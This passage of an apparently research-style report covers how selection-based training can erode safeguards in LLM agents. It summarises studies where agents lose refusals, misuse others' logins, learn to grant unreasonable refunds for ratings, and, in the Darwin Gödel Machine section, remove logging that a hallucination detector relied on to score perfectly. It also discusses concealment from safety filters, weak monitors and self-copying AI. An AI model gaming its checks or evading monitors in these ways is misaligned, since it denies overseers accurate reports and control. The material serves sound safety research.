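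Small populations sometimes fail for the simpler reason that, by chance, no test shows which variants are better. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested variants in pairs, adding noise to the model's weights to make one and subtracting the same noise to make the other. A pair gives no information if both variants answer the same number of questions correctly. If this happens with probability q, the chance that all N pairs are uninformative is qᴺ. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and 16 questions per test, q was about 0.19, so two pairs would both be uninformative less than 4 per cent of the time.

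Training with two pairs collapsed anyway. The program rescaled the results by their standard deviation, and with only two results, any difference, however tiny, then produces a step of the same size. Without the rescaling, the same model improved to about 55 per cent accuracy. The smallest model avoided collapse on the mathematics problems but didn't improve. Ranking agents has a similar drawback in a small population, because a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of thirty, which gives more weight to luck.

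Drift occurs in evolution strategies too. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculated how far a model moves through luck alone. If none of its d weights affected the score, the expected squared distance after T steps would be

α²Td/N

The main experiment used a model with about 4 billion weights, 30 variants per step and α = 0.00075. The formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. Almost all of the movement was therefore drift, although the model also learned its tasks. GRPO, a standard gradient-based method, reached similar accuracy while moving the weights only about a hundredth as far. According to the formula, four times as many variants would halve the drift distance, but these measurements all used 30.

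A single outlier has less lasting influence here than in a program that copies the winner, where the copy inherits everything. Z can't exceed √(N − 1), which is about 5.4 for 30 variants. With the settings Hoy and colleagues used, even a variant that beat all the others by an enormous margin would move the model only about 9 per cent of the way towards that variant. With 1,000 variants and the same ratio of step size to noise, the figure would be under 2 per cent.

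Larger populations produce more outliers during training. Sarkar and colleagues used up to 1,048,576 variants per step to train a language model from scratch, and concluded that this kind of training needs large populations. At that size, a fault that arises in one variant in a million has a 65 per cent chance of appearing at least once in any given step. Their variants only predicted text, but variants of an agent could act while the program scored them.

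Researchers disagree about whether this drift damages abilities the score doesn't cover. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number puzzles with 30 variants per step. Its accuracy on an unrelated test of everyday reasoning fell about 10 per cent from its peak, and the decline continued after the puzzle score stopped improving. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent over four tasks, while instruction-following improved slightly.

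Ba and colleagues also found that the weights moved a lot, but the models mostly kept their other abilities. They attribute the losses that Abdi and colleagues found to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so their result doesn't rule out that explanation. A direct test would be to repeat the training with different numbers of variants and check whether larger populations lead to less forgetting, as the drift formula suggests.

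## Safety traits that the score does not measure

The score in those experiments did not measure general knowledge or everyday reasoning. Many safeguards also go unmeasured. For example, an agent usually earns no extra points on coding tasks for asking before it deletes a file or for refusing to use another person's password. Whether such a safeguard persists depends on how often copies lose it and on whether losing it happens to raise or lower the score.

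### When losses and selection balance

Suppose a share q of the agents lacks a safeguard, and losing it lowers an agent's score by a fraction s. If the program copies agents in proportion to their scores, the average agent leaves 1 − sq copies for every copy that an agent with the safeguard leaves. A fraction U of the copies then loses the safeguard through mutation. The share that still has it in the next round is

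1 − q′ = (1 − q)(1 − U)/(1 − sq)

This share stops changing when 1 − sq equals 1 − U, which gives

q = U/s

If 1 per cent of copies lose the safeguard (U = 0.01) and the loss lowers the score by 5 per cent (s = 0.05), the share without it settles at U/s, or 20 per cent. Biologists call this mutation–selection balance. If U is greater than s, selection can't remove copies without the safeguard as fast as they appear, and the safeguard disappears. This is the error threshold applied to a single trait.

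The table shows the share of agents without the safeguard when U is 1 per cent, every agent starts with the safeguard, and mutations never restore it.

| Effect of the loss on the score | After 50 rounds | After 200 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% lower | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5% lower | 36% | 78% | All |
| None | 39% | 87% | All |
| 5% higher | 75% | Over 99.9% | All |

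The fourth row describes Hintze's self-copying models, where facts decayed because they did not affect selection. A safeguard that helps only slightly can also be lost. Suppose its absence ruins the result on one task in 200 and makes no difference to the others. Then s is about 0.005, half of U, and the safeguard eventually disappears. To keep the safeguard in 95 per cent of the agents, about one task in five would have to depend on it.

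Lowering the mutation rate reduces the unprotected share in proportion. The effect of stronger selection depends on whether losing the safeguard lowers or raises an agent's score. Breeding from only the top tenth of agents instead of the top half roughly doubles the effect of a small score difference on an agent's number of copies. It would therefore halve the unprotected share if losing the safeguard lowered the score slightly, but spread the loss about twice as fast if losing it raised the score. The formula assumes a large population. In a small one, chance can remove the last protected agent even when the safeguard helps. Kimura's formula gives the rough probability of this.

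Biologists derived the balance for harmful genes, and its application to safeguards is original to this report. The rates in the table are illustrative, not measured from real agents.

### When high scorers are less cautious

Many safety traits are a matter of degree, such as how often an agent asks for permission. Selection on the score shifts every inherited trait that is correlated with it. If the correlation is r and the relationship is linear, an agent one standard deviation above average in score is, on average, r standard deviations above average in the trait. Parents lead the population by i standard deviations in score, where i is the selection intensity, so the trait's average changes in one round by

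i × r

standard deviations. Biologists call this a correlated response. It is the covariance term of the Price equation, with the safety trait in place of the score, and it assumes that copies inherit the trait in full.

Suppose caution has a correlation of −0.2 with the score, perhaps because asking for permission takes time. When the top quarter breeds, i is 1.27, and average caution falls by about 0.25 standard deviations per round. A developer could easily overlook such a weak correlation, since about 40 per cent of the parents would still be more cautious than the average agent.

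How far caution falls depends on diversity. In a population of 100 agents with fully inherited scores and no mutation, copies of the best agent take over after about four rounds. That agent started about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score, so its expected caution is 0.2 × 2.5, or 0.5 standard deviations below average. Caution then stops falling because the agents no longer differ. If mutation renews the variation each round and the correlation persists, caution keeps falling by 0.25 standard deviations a round. After ten rounds it is 2.5 standard deviations below the original average, lower than that of more than 99 per cent of the original agents.

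The variation that lets caution fall would also let a developer prevent the fall. If the program ranked agents by their score plus 0.2 times their caution, both in standard deviations, average caution would stay the same and the gain in score would be only about 2 per cent smaller. But the developer would have to be able to measure caution, and the ranking would also favour agents that were cautious only during tests.

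This application is also the report's own, and the correlation of −0.2 is invented. The real correlation could be positive, for instance if careful agents make fewer mistakes.

### Agents that lose safeguards as they improve

Existing studies have mostly compared agents before and after self-improvement. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with agents that changed their own weights, memories, tools or workflows. One coding agent, whose weights did not change, spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising useful strategies from its past attempts. With these strategies added to its instructions, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

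Another test came closer to selection-based training. A program called AFlow generated variants of a workflow, the series of steps in which a model handles a task, and searched for the one that scored best on programming problems. After 20 iterations, refusals of harmful requests had fallen from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers independently and then chose among them. The last step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which can do more damage when the request is harmful. This could be a correlated response, with detail raising the score and reducing safety. But the changes could also have reduced safety by accident, since the before-and-after comparison doesn't show what would have happened to workflows changed without selection.

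The losses also differed in speed. When models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent that learned from its memory remained stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A developer who tested safety only occasionally could miss such a change until long after it happened.

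Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Adding a safety instruction to the last step of the evolved workflow reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 83.1 to 77.5 per cent.

### An experiment with overlapping safeguards

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studies programs that edit an agent's harness, which is the prompts, notes and rules around a model whose weights stay fixed. In each generation, the program alters the harness, runs the old and new versions on the same batch of tasks, and uses an acceptance rule to decide whether to keep the change. This is in effect a population of two, a parent and one altered copy. To separate luck from selection, the researchers deliberately deleted safeguards and recorded which deletions survived.

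One set of tasks took place in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The agent's notes held logins for several apps, and in some tasks, the traps, the login for the app it needed belonged to someone else. The harness had four safeguards:

- Each note named the owner of the login.
- The agent had to compare a noted login with the user's own before using it.
- It had to check after logging in that the account was the right one.
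- It was never to act on another person's account.

In a second set, the agent's task was to clear out old entries in a simulated computer-operations service called OpsSim. The traps made it tempting to use a command so broad that it would also delete entries still in use. Four other safeguards applied there, including a rule to ask the owner first.

So and colleagues measured the harm for all 16 combinations of the four safeguards in each setting. With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the AppWorld agent misused logins in about 69 per cent of the traps without safeguards and in none with all four. Either of the first two safeguards alone kept misuse below 5 per cent, the limit for calling a harness protected. Deleting one of them therefore had almost no visible effect while the other remained, and the researchers call such a deletion masked. Deletions that left the harness protected caused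 new harm in 1.6 per cent of traps, compared with 42.2 per cent for deletions that left it unprotected. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four traps, so even checking every trap would have revealed a masked deletion only about 6 per cent of the time.

The study used ten acceptance rules across 411 improvement loops, most of which lasted eight generations. In 393 loops, the program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard each generation. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely.

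### Losing safeguards by luck

In AppWorld, deleting a safeguard made little real difference to the agent's success, so in most cases whether a deletion was accepted depended on luck in the tests. The simplest acceptance rule, greedy, keeps any new version that solves more tasks than its parent, and it accepted 48 per cent of the deletions. Five of its six loops ended unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. The deletions did not improve the agents. On new tasks without traps, the final versions solved 35.8 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the original.

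A stricter rule accepts a new version only if its lead is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. This rule accepted 4 per cent of the deletions, and none of the six loops that used it became unprotected.

That protection greatly limited adaptation. The stricter rule accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the greedy rule. The significance test also slows drift without stopping it. According to calculations by So and colleagues, if the program kept proposing deletions, the risk of an unprotected harness would reach 19 per cent after 64 generations and 77 per cent after 200.

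### Why more testing can remove more safeguards

A significance test protects safeguards only if they cost little. Let g be the average gain in success from deleting a safeguard, n the number of tasks in a batch, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task. The gain in units of its own uncertainty is

z = g√n/σ

The greedy rule accepts the deletion with a probability of about Φ(z), and the significance test with a probability of about Φ(z − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the deletion has no effect, the greedy rule accepts it about 50 per cent of the time and the significance test about 5 per cent, whatever the batch size. In practice, ties make the greedy rule's figure somewhat lower. If g is a fifth of σ, the significance test accepts the deletion about 23 per cent of the time with 20 tasks,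 35 per cent with 40, and 71 per cent with 120.

The researchers could test this in OpsSim because its safeguards took up steps. When the DeepSeek agent had only three steps per task, it solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and all of them with none. With this limit, 7 of 12 loops with the significance test and 11 of 12 greedy loops lost their protection. With four steps per task, when the safeguards did not seem to reduce the agent's success on tasks, 2 of 12 loops with the test and 5 of 12 greedy loops lost theirs.

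Next, So and colleagues varied how much agents were hindered by one safeguard, the rule to ask the owner before deleting anything. They did this by having some owners never reply. The table shows how many loops lost protection under the significance test.

| Success lost because of the safeguard | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks per batch | 120 tasks per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points | Not tested | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
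| 8.3 points | Not tested | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 points | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Not tested |

With larger batches, selection removed safeguards that lowered the score by smaller amounts. The comparison between batches of 20 and 40 tasks is more reliable than the results from batches of 120, which drew repeatedly from a pool of only 60 tasks. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 deletions that the 120-task loops accepted. Their results therefore support the direction of the effect but not the exact score reduction at which safeguards lose protection.

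Averaging more tests, the usual remedy for noisy scores, can therefore remove safeguards that noise would have preserved, unless the developer also scores safety.

### Lost reserves

Testing directly for harm prevented the worst outcomes. Under one rule, each new version that passed the greedy rule was also put through 120 trap tests and rejected if it caused new harm or exceeded the 5 per cent limit. None of the six AppWorld loops run under this rule became unprotected. But a single deletion could have left five of the six final versions unprotected, whereas the original could lose any one safeguard and remain protected.

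The lack of backup safeguards mattered when the researchers switched final versions that were still protected with DeepSeek to a weaker Qwen model. With Qwen, versions from loops without a significance test misused logins in 30 per cent of trap runs, compared with 0.4 per cent for versions from loops with one. The weaker model relied mainly on the notes that named each login's owner, so it had little other protection when those notes were gone. With two stronger models, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points. Developers therefore have more reason to repeat the safety tests when they move an evolved harness to a weaker model than to a stronger one.

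Harm can also enter through text that nobody has labelled as a safeguard. So and colleagues ran GEPA, the program that evolves prompts, three times and scored only task success. All three final prompts kept the rules about logins word for word, but in two of them the template for notes had become an instruction to log in with whatever details the note contained. With these two prompts, DeepSeek still obeyed the rules, but the Qwen model misused logins in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 with the original prompt. Three GEPA runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

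The loops with free rewriting give a rough idea of U. When the researchers asked the language model to make the harness cheaper to run, another model judged that 14 per cent of the new versions weakened a safeguard that had been intact in the parent. If each of these versions weakened one of the four safeguards, the average rate was about 3.5 per cent per safeguard. By the balance formula, a safeguard must then be worth more than 3.5 per cent of the score to persist. The rate might well be lower without the request to save money. The judge found no weakened safeguards among 40 edits that only added tips.

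### Two remedies and a record of failed predictions

The simpler remedy is to protect the safety text from mutation, much as Hintze confined mutations to the part of a model that played the game. In four loops with free rewriting, the program restored the parent's safety text before each test. The final versions solved 72.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 60 per cent for the greedy loops, and caused no harm with DeepSeek. However, an agent's behaviour can still change when its safety text is fixed. One final version had gained a tip elsewhere in its instructions that discouraged extra account checks.

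The other remedy tests the reserve itself by removing each safeguard in turn from a proposed new version. The program accepts the version only if it stays protected every time. All six AppWorld loops with this test stayed protected, and success on ordinary tasks did not fall. In OpsSim with three steps per task, the test also protected all six loops, but the agents solved 35 percentage points fewer tasks than those from greedy loops because they kept three safeguards that reduced task success. Freezing only the rule to ask the owner protected all six loops and reduced task success by about 5 points, but the developer must already know which safeguard matters most. Testing with whole safeguards removed also did not stop the language model from weakening the wording of a rule.

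So and colleagues registered 177 predictions before the corresponding tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held. Of the other seven, three effects were in the predicted direction but too small, two were larger than predicted, and in two cases a rule that tested for harm protected less well than expected. The researchers first predicted that selection would remove safeguards in AppWorld, but turned to drift as the explanation when that effect did not appear in a second sample. The batch-size result has stronger support because a simulation fixed in advance had predicted it.

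The study shows how acceptance rules treat deletions, but not how often real training programs produce them, because the researchers planted most of the deletions themselves. Each setting had only one kind of harm. In three other test environments, strong models mostly avoided the harm even without written safeguards. The loops had only one parent and one copy at a time, so the study doesn't show what happens in a population of many agents, where protected and unprotected versions can coexist.

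### The dispute over breeding AI

People wrote the acceptance rules in these loops and decided what counted as success, yet the safeguards still disappeared. This bears on a dispute over whether human control over copying is enough to keep evolving AI safe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry began the latest round of that dispute with an April 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which raised the concern that breeding for cognitive ability may erode human control. That concern amounts to expecting controllability to correlate negatively with the score.

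Researchers argue that control over AI reproduction must be complete because incomplete control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Suppose a safety filter removes 99 per cent of the agents that misbehave openly but only half of those that conceal it. If the two groups start out equal in size, concealers outnumber open misbehavers 50 to 1 after one round. Their article's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes restricting replication and changing selection so that deception becomes a disadvantage.

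Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution need not make AI selfish. They define a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many dog breeds became gentle and obedient because breeders wanted them to be, and developers likewise have reasons to remove deceitful or domineering AI systems. They agree that systems that copied themselves without supervision could be very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems for their ability to kill.

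*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's response to the April article, adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. Boudry also rejects the idea that copying by many different users amounts to natural selection, since thousands of farmers and dog owners with different preferences also bred plants and animals. The users' varied aims make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards the same selfish type.

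The chess comparison supports Boudry's claim that ability does not automatically bring a desire for power. It is less informative about safeguards, because a chess program has no permission checks that slow it down and that selection for winning could remove. Boudry's other main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which coding agents rewrite themselves. He calls it domesticated because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. But So and colleagues note that the program removed the logging that its own detector of false statements relied on. Human control over copying did not preserve this logging, which the tests did not reward.

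Boudry published a shorter version of the argument in the same journal, as a commentary titled *Domesticated, not feral*. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues named a trade-off between usefulness and controllability as another risk of breeding, besides the difficulty of testing for rare failures. They argued that deception gives AI systems influence over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to copy themselves with inherited variation. They cited experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions, but acknowledged that this ability had not evolved. Because the harm could be large, they called for precaution before the evidence is complete.

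In *What Does AI Want?*, a further response, Boudry accepts that people will probably have to judge AI systems by their outward behaviour, which carries some risk. Boudry notes that breeders did the same for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and objects that precaution also causes harm, citing deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. Boudry thinks that when language models deceive, they are only imitating deceptive people, because a deployed model's future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

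That last argument is weaker for selection-based training, because an agent's score determines how many copies it leaves. A variant that misleads the grader can therefore spread. The agents that exploited the faulty spreadsheet grader in Zeng and colleagues' study spread this way, although they didn't need any intention to deceive.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two harms as one. Agents can lose safeguards, or they can acquire a drive to preserve themselves and dominate. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues and by So and colleagues, agents lost safeguards while people controlled the copying, but neither study shows agents acquiring that drive. Boudry's position is therefore compatible with these results, as long as nobody takes "domesticated" as a reason to skip safety tests.

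### What evidence would decide

The most direct test of the claim about controllability would be to measure how controllable each agent in a population is, for example by how reliably it stops when told to, and compare that with its score. Detecting a correlation of −0.2 with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about 194 independently produced agents. Closely related agents would add less evidence, because they share abilities and faults. If the correlation stayed near zero as the agents became more capable, Boudry's chess example would look more representative. If it were clearly negative, and more strongly so at higher scores, the case that control erodes would be much stronger.

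A second experiment would run the same mutations in two populations, one that copies the best scorers and one that copies agents at random. If safeguards disappeared equally fast in both, selection would not be the cause, and the remedy would be to reduce or redirect mutation. If they disappeared faster under selection, that would mean the safeguards lower agents' scores. Repeating the comparison with different population sizes and selection intensities would also test the two formulas at the start of this section.

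For deception, the evidence that would count, according to Boudry, is deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations because of an inherited tendency that helps them be selected. Müller and colleagues' argument about imperfect control suggests looking for this by training otherwise identical populations under monitors of different quality, then testing the agents with a much better monitor that played no part in selection. Concealed misbehaviour that built up over the generations under the weaker monitors would support their concern.

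Such tests require a record of which agent descended from which. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep these records for prompts, memories, tools, model changes and deployment settings. They also propose assessing whether a system can create new instances, pass on changes, produce variation, undergo selection and act on outside systems. Selection-based training has heredity, variation and selection by design, so programs differ mainly in how much access agents have to the outside world and in whether agents can start copies themselves. Rana and Singh want firm limits on both, including bans on agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Their letter contains no data, but lineage records would let a developer find the first copy to lose a safeguard and check whether its descendants then multiplied faster than the rest.

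## Methods that keep a population diverse

Protected and unprotected agents can coexist in a population only until one kind takes over. Weaker selection delays the takeover, and computer scientists have developed other methods to preserve diversity. Some reward agents for being different, and others restrict which agents compete with each other.

All these methods keep some unusual agents that plain selection would discard. They usually rely on a measure of difference that the developer chooses, and that choice determines which unusual agents survive.

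### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing lowers an agent's score if other agents resemble it, as if similar agents had to split a prize. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, gives the usual formula. In its simplest form, the shared score of agent x is

f(x) / Σ sh(x, y), with sh(x, y) = max(0, 1 − d(x, y)/σ)

Here f(x) is the ordinary score and d(x, y) is the distance between agents x and y. Agents further apart than σ do not affect each other's scores. The sum includes x itself, for which sh is 1, so an agent with no others within σ keeps its full score.

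The table applies the formula to three invented agents, using two measures of distance. One is the difference in how many web pages the agents open per task, with σ set to 10 pages. The other is the difference in how often they ask for permission, with σ set to 10 percentage points.

| Agent | Score | Pages opened per task | Shared score by pages | Tasks in which it asks permission | Shared score by permission |
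|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 44.4 | 30% | 80 |
| B | 76 | 12 | 42.2 | 0% | 38 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0% | 25 |

If distance is measured by pages opened, A and B are 2 apart, so sh is 0.8 and each of their scores is divided by 1.8. C has no close neighbor, so it keeps its full score and moves from last place to first. If distance is measured by requests for permission, B and C are identical because neither ever asks, so their scores are halved, while A keeps its full 80.

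Fitness sharing protects an unusual agent more as the number of similar agents grows. If seven identical agents each score 80, each has a shared score of 80/7, or about 11.4, so an eighth agent that resembles none of them outranks them with a score of 12.

Sudholt reviews proofs about a simple test problem called TwoMax. Each candidate is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of zeros or the number of ones, whichever is larger. The two best strings, all zeros and all ones, differ in every position. A small population without a diversity method almost always ends up at just one of them, and the expected time to find both is at least of order nⁿ. With fitness sharing and a population of μ ≥ 3, that time is at most of order μn log n.

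One version of sharing compares whole populations and keeps the group with the highest total shared score. On TwoMax, this version always keeps the members with the fewest and the most 1s, even if one of them has the worst score. The equivalent in an agent population would be to always keep the most extreme agent at each end of the chosen scale.

Fitness sharing can also eliminate the best agents. Sudholt gives the example of a population of two, both copies of the best string, that produces four more exact copies and two mutants with one wrong digit each. Sharing lowers the fitness of the six identical copies so much that the two mutants outrank them and form the next population. A developer who uses sharing should therefore save the best agent separately.

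The results of two related methods depend heavily on how difference is defined. The first forbids exact duplicates, which is too weak a rule to find both ends of TwoMax because the population fills up with strings that differ by a single digit. Hintze's mutant with the misspelled comment would count as new under this rule. The second method, clearing, lets only the best few agents in each niche keep their scores and sets the rest to zero. Selection then no longer distinguishes among the cleared agents, so they drift. On TwoMax, this drift helps some of them cross the low-scoring region between the two peaks. In AI agents, selection would also stop preserving safeguards that normally help the score.

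### Crowding and islands

In deterministic crowding, an altered copy competes only with its own parent and replaces that parent if it scores at least as well. A population of eight then consists of eight separate lines of descent. On TwoMax, each line is equally likely to reach either end, so eight lines find both ends with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻⁷, or about 99 per cent.

Under crowding, only its own offspring can replace a low-scoring outlier. A fault also can't spread between lines, though it can arise separately in several of them. Suppose there are eight lines, each line accepts 50 altered copies, and 1 per cent of altered copies gain a fault that does not affect the score. Each line then has about a 39 per cent chance of carrying the fault. The chance that at least one line carries it is 98 per cent, but the chance that all eight do is only about 1 in 1,700. A developer with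 a reliable test for the fault would almost certainly find a clean agent to deploy, but would almost certainly have trained a faulty one too.

Each line also resembles one of So and colleagues' greedy loops, which often lost their protection by chance. Crowding also accepts ties, so it would let through even more deletions that look harmless.

Island models divide the population into groups, called islands, that evolve separately and exchange a few agents at fixed intervals. The pattern of connections between islands determines how fast a successful agent can spread. If eight islands form a one-way ring and exchange agents every ten rounds, a lineage needs seven exchanges, or about 70 rounds, to reach the last island. If every island sends agents to every other, the lineage can reach all of them in one exchange.

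Sudholt describes a problem, constructed with Lässig, on which islands with migration succeed quickly while isolated islands and a single large population usually take exponentially long. The program must make a series of choices, and a wrong choice looks as good as a right one until it leads to a dead end. As a simplified illustration, suppose there are ten choices, each a coin toss. With eight isolated islands, the chance that any of them gets all ten right is less than 1 per cent. If the islands copy the most successful one after each choice, they fail only if all eight get the same choice wrong, so their chance of success is about 96 per cent.

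Islands separate groups of agents except during scheduled migrations. An outlier can therefore survive on its own island even if it would lose to agents elsewhere, and a harmful agent that wins on one island takes time to spread to the others. Developers could use that time to test the migrants, which are far fewer than the whole population. But islands restrict only copying, so they don't stop a harmful agent from acting on outside systems.

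### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search, which Lehman helped develop, selects agents only for being different and ignores the score. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, gives the measure of novelty:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours of x, so ρ is the average distance to them. Neighbours can also come from an archive of past behaviours, so a behaviour becomes less novel once an agent has shown it. In the three-agent example, if distance is the difference in pages opened, k = 2 and the archive is empty, then A has a novelty of 16, B 15 and C 29. The program would copy C first, even if C did its work badly.

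Novelty search can beat ordinary selection on deceptive problems, where the path to the best solution leads through poor ones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) notes that it works less well when there are very many possible behaviours, and that researchers have often combined it with selection for performance. Of the methods in this section, novelty search favours outliers most directly. If difference is measured by the number of files an agent changes, an agent that wipes a disk counts as extremely novel. Once the archive has recorded that behaviour, novelty search rewards agents that do something else not seen before.

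Mouret and Clune's own method, MAP-Elites, keeps the best agent of each kind. The developer chooses a performance score and a few features, then divides each feature into intervals. Two features with ten intervals each give a grid of 100 cells, and each cell is a niche. The program works as follows:

1. It creates some random agents, measures their features and performance, and puts each in its cell, keeping only the best one per cell.
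2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the agent in it.
3. It measures the copy and finds its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, the copy moves in. If it is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if it performs better.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until time runs out or enough cells are full.

A new agent can fill an empty cell however poorly it performs, and it stays there until a better agent of the same kind appears. Every occupant is equally likely to become a parent, so an agent that solves 5 per cent of its tasks has as many offspring, on average, as one that solves 95 per cent.

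The choice of features therefore directly affects safety. If one feature is the number of files deleted without permission, the grid will hold the best-performing agent at every level of deletion, including the highest. If no feature measures deletion, each cell keeps its top performer whether or not it deletes files, so a careful agent that scores 70 loses its place to a reckless one that scores 72. A developer could measure deletion but bar agents from the cells above an acceptable level.

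A grid can also show how performance varies with the features, which Mouret and Clune designed theirs to do. For example, it can show how fast a robot can be at each height and weight. A grid with caution as a feature would show how much performance the most cautious agents give up. That is relevant to the dispute between Boudry and Müller and colleagues, although the grid keeps only the best agent of each kind, so it gives little information about the average agent.

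### Subpopulations that evolve at different speeds

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) uses islands to correct short-sighted selection. Population-based training, which combines gradient training with selection as Xu and colleagues' system does, often favours agents that are currently ahead. For example, a lower learning rate often brings a quick gain but makes later discoveries less likely. Selection can therefore lower the learning rate too far, much as it lowered the mutation rate in Clune and colleagues' digital organisms.

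Doulazmi and colleagues divided 32 agents into four groups of eight. One group went through selection every million training steps, and the others every 10, 25 and 50 million. In each round of selection, altered copies of a group's best quarter replace its worst quarter. Any better agents from other groups replace those in the third quarter. Agents from slower groups keep their weights and training settings, while those from faster groups keep only their weights and adopt the settings of the best agent in the group they join, so that short-sighted settings do not spread to the slow groups.

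The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots, with seven runs each. The table shows typical rewards after a billion steps. The agents in the "No copying" column trained independently with randomly chosen settings.

| Robot | No copying | Ordinary population-based training | Four speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
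| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Ordinary population-based training did worse than no copying on four of the five robots. On Walker2D it led by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps, but then barely improved. In another experiment, every agent kept the same fixed settings and the program copied only weights. Ordinary population-based training could still fall behind independent agents, so the loss of diversity alone could do damage. Slower selection helped, but the best speed varied from robot to robot.

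The study measured only reward. In the slowest group, a weak agent can train for up to 50 million steps before the program replaces it. This gives an agent that improves late time to catch up, but it would also give a harmful agent that long to act. This already matters beyond robots because AgileRL's *Multi-Frequency Selection*, a guide to a reinforcement learning library, also offers the method for fine-tuning language models. The guide recommends at least 16 agents.

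### An archive of self-modifying coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Boudry's example of domesticated AI, preserves diversity by keeping old agents in an archive. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it uses tests instead of proofs. The archive starts with one coding agent. In each iteration, the program picks parents from the archive, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The underlying language model stays the same.

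The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 20 per cent of tasks and has no offspring is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves 50 per cent and has ten. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance, except any with a perfect score.

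After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
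| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but comparing it with the full method overstates the value of diversity. That version always built on the latest working agent, even if that agent was worse than its parent, so it lacked selection for high scores as well as an archive. A fairer comparison is with plain selection, in which the system always builds on the best agent, and there the benefit is 8 to 10 points. That estimate is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full method on Polyglot. One run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

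The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full set, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent and the original 14.2, a gain of 16.5 points compared with 24 on the 50 tasks. Some of that difference is probably because choosing the highest scorer tends to favour an agent whose score was raised by luck.

Low-scoring agents contributed. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. But the archive's entry test checks only whether an agent works, not whether it is safe, and the program never deletes an agent that has passed.

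The removed logging that So and colleagues mention comes from another experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues asked the program to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had not used. One agent removed the logging, despite instructions not to change the markers that the detector looked for, and reached a perfect score after two modifications. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67 out of 2. Cheating was more common when agents could see the detector's code. The researchers ran everything in a sandbox and found no sign of malicious behaviour.

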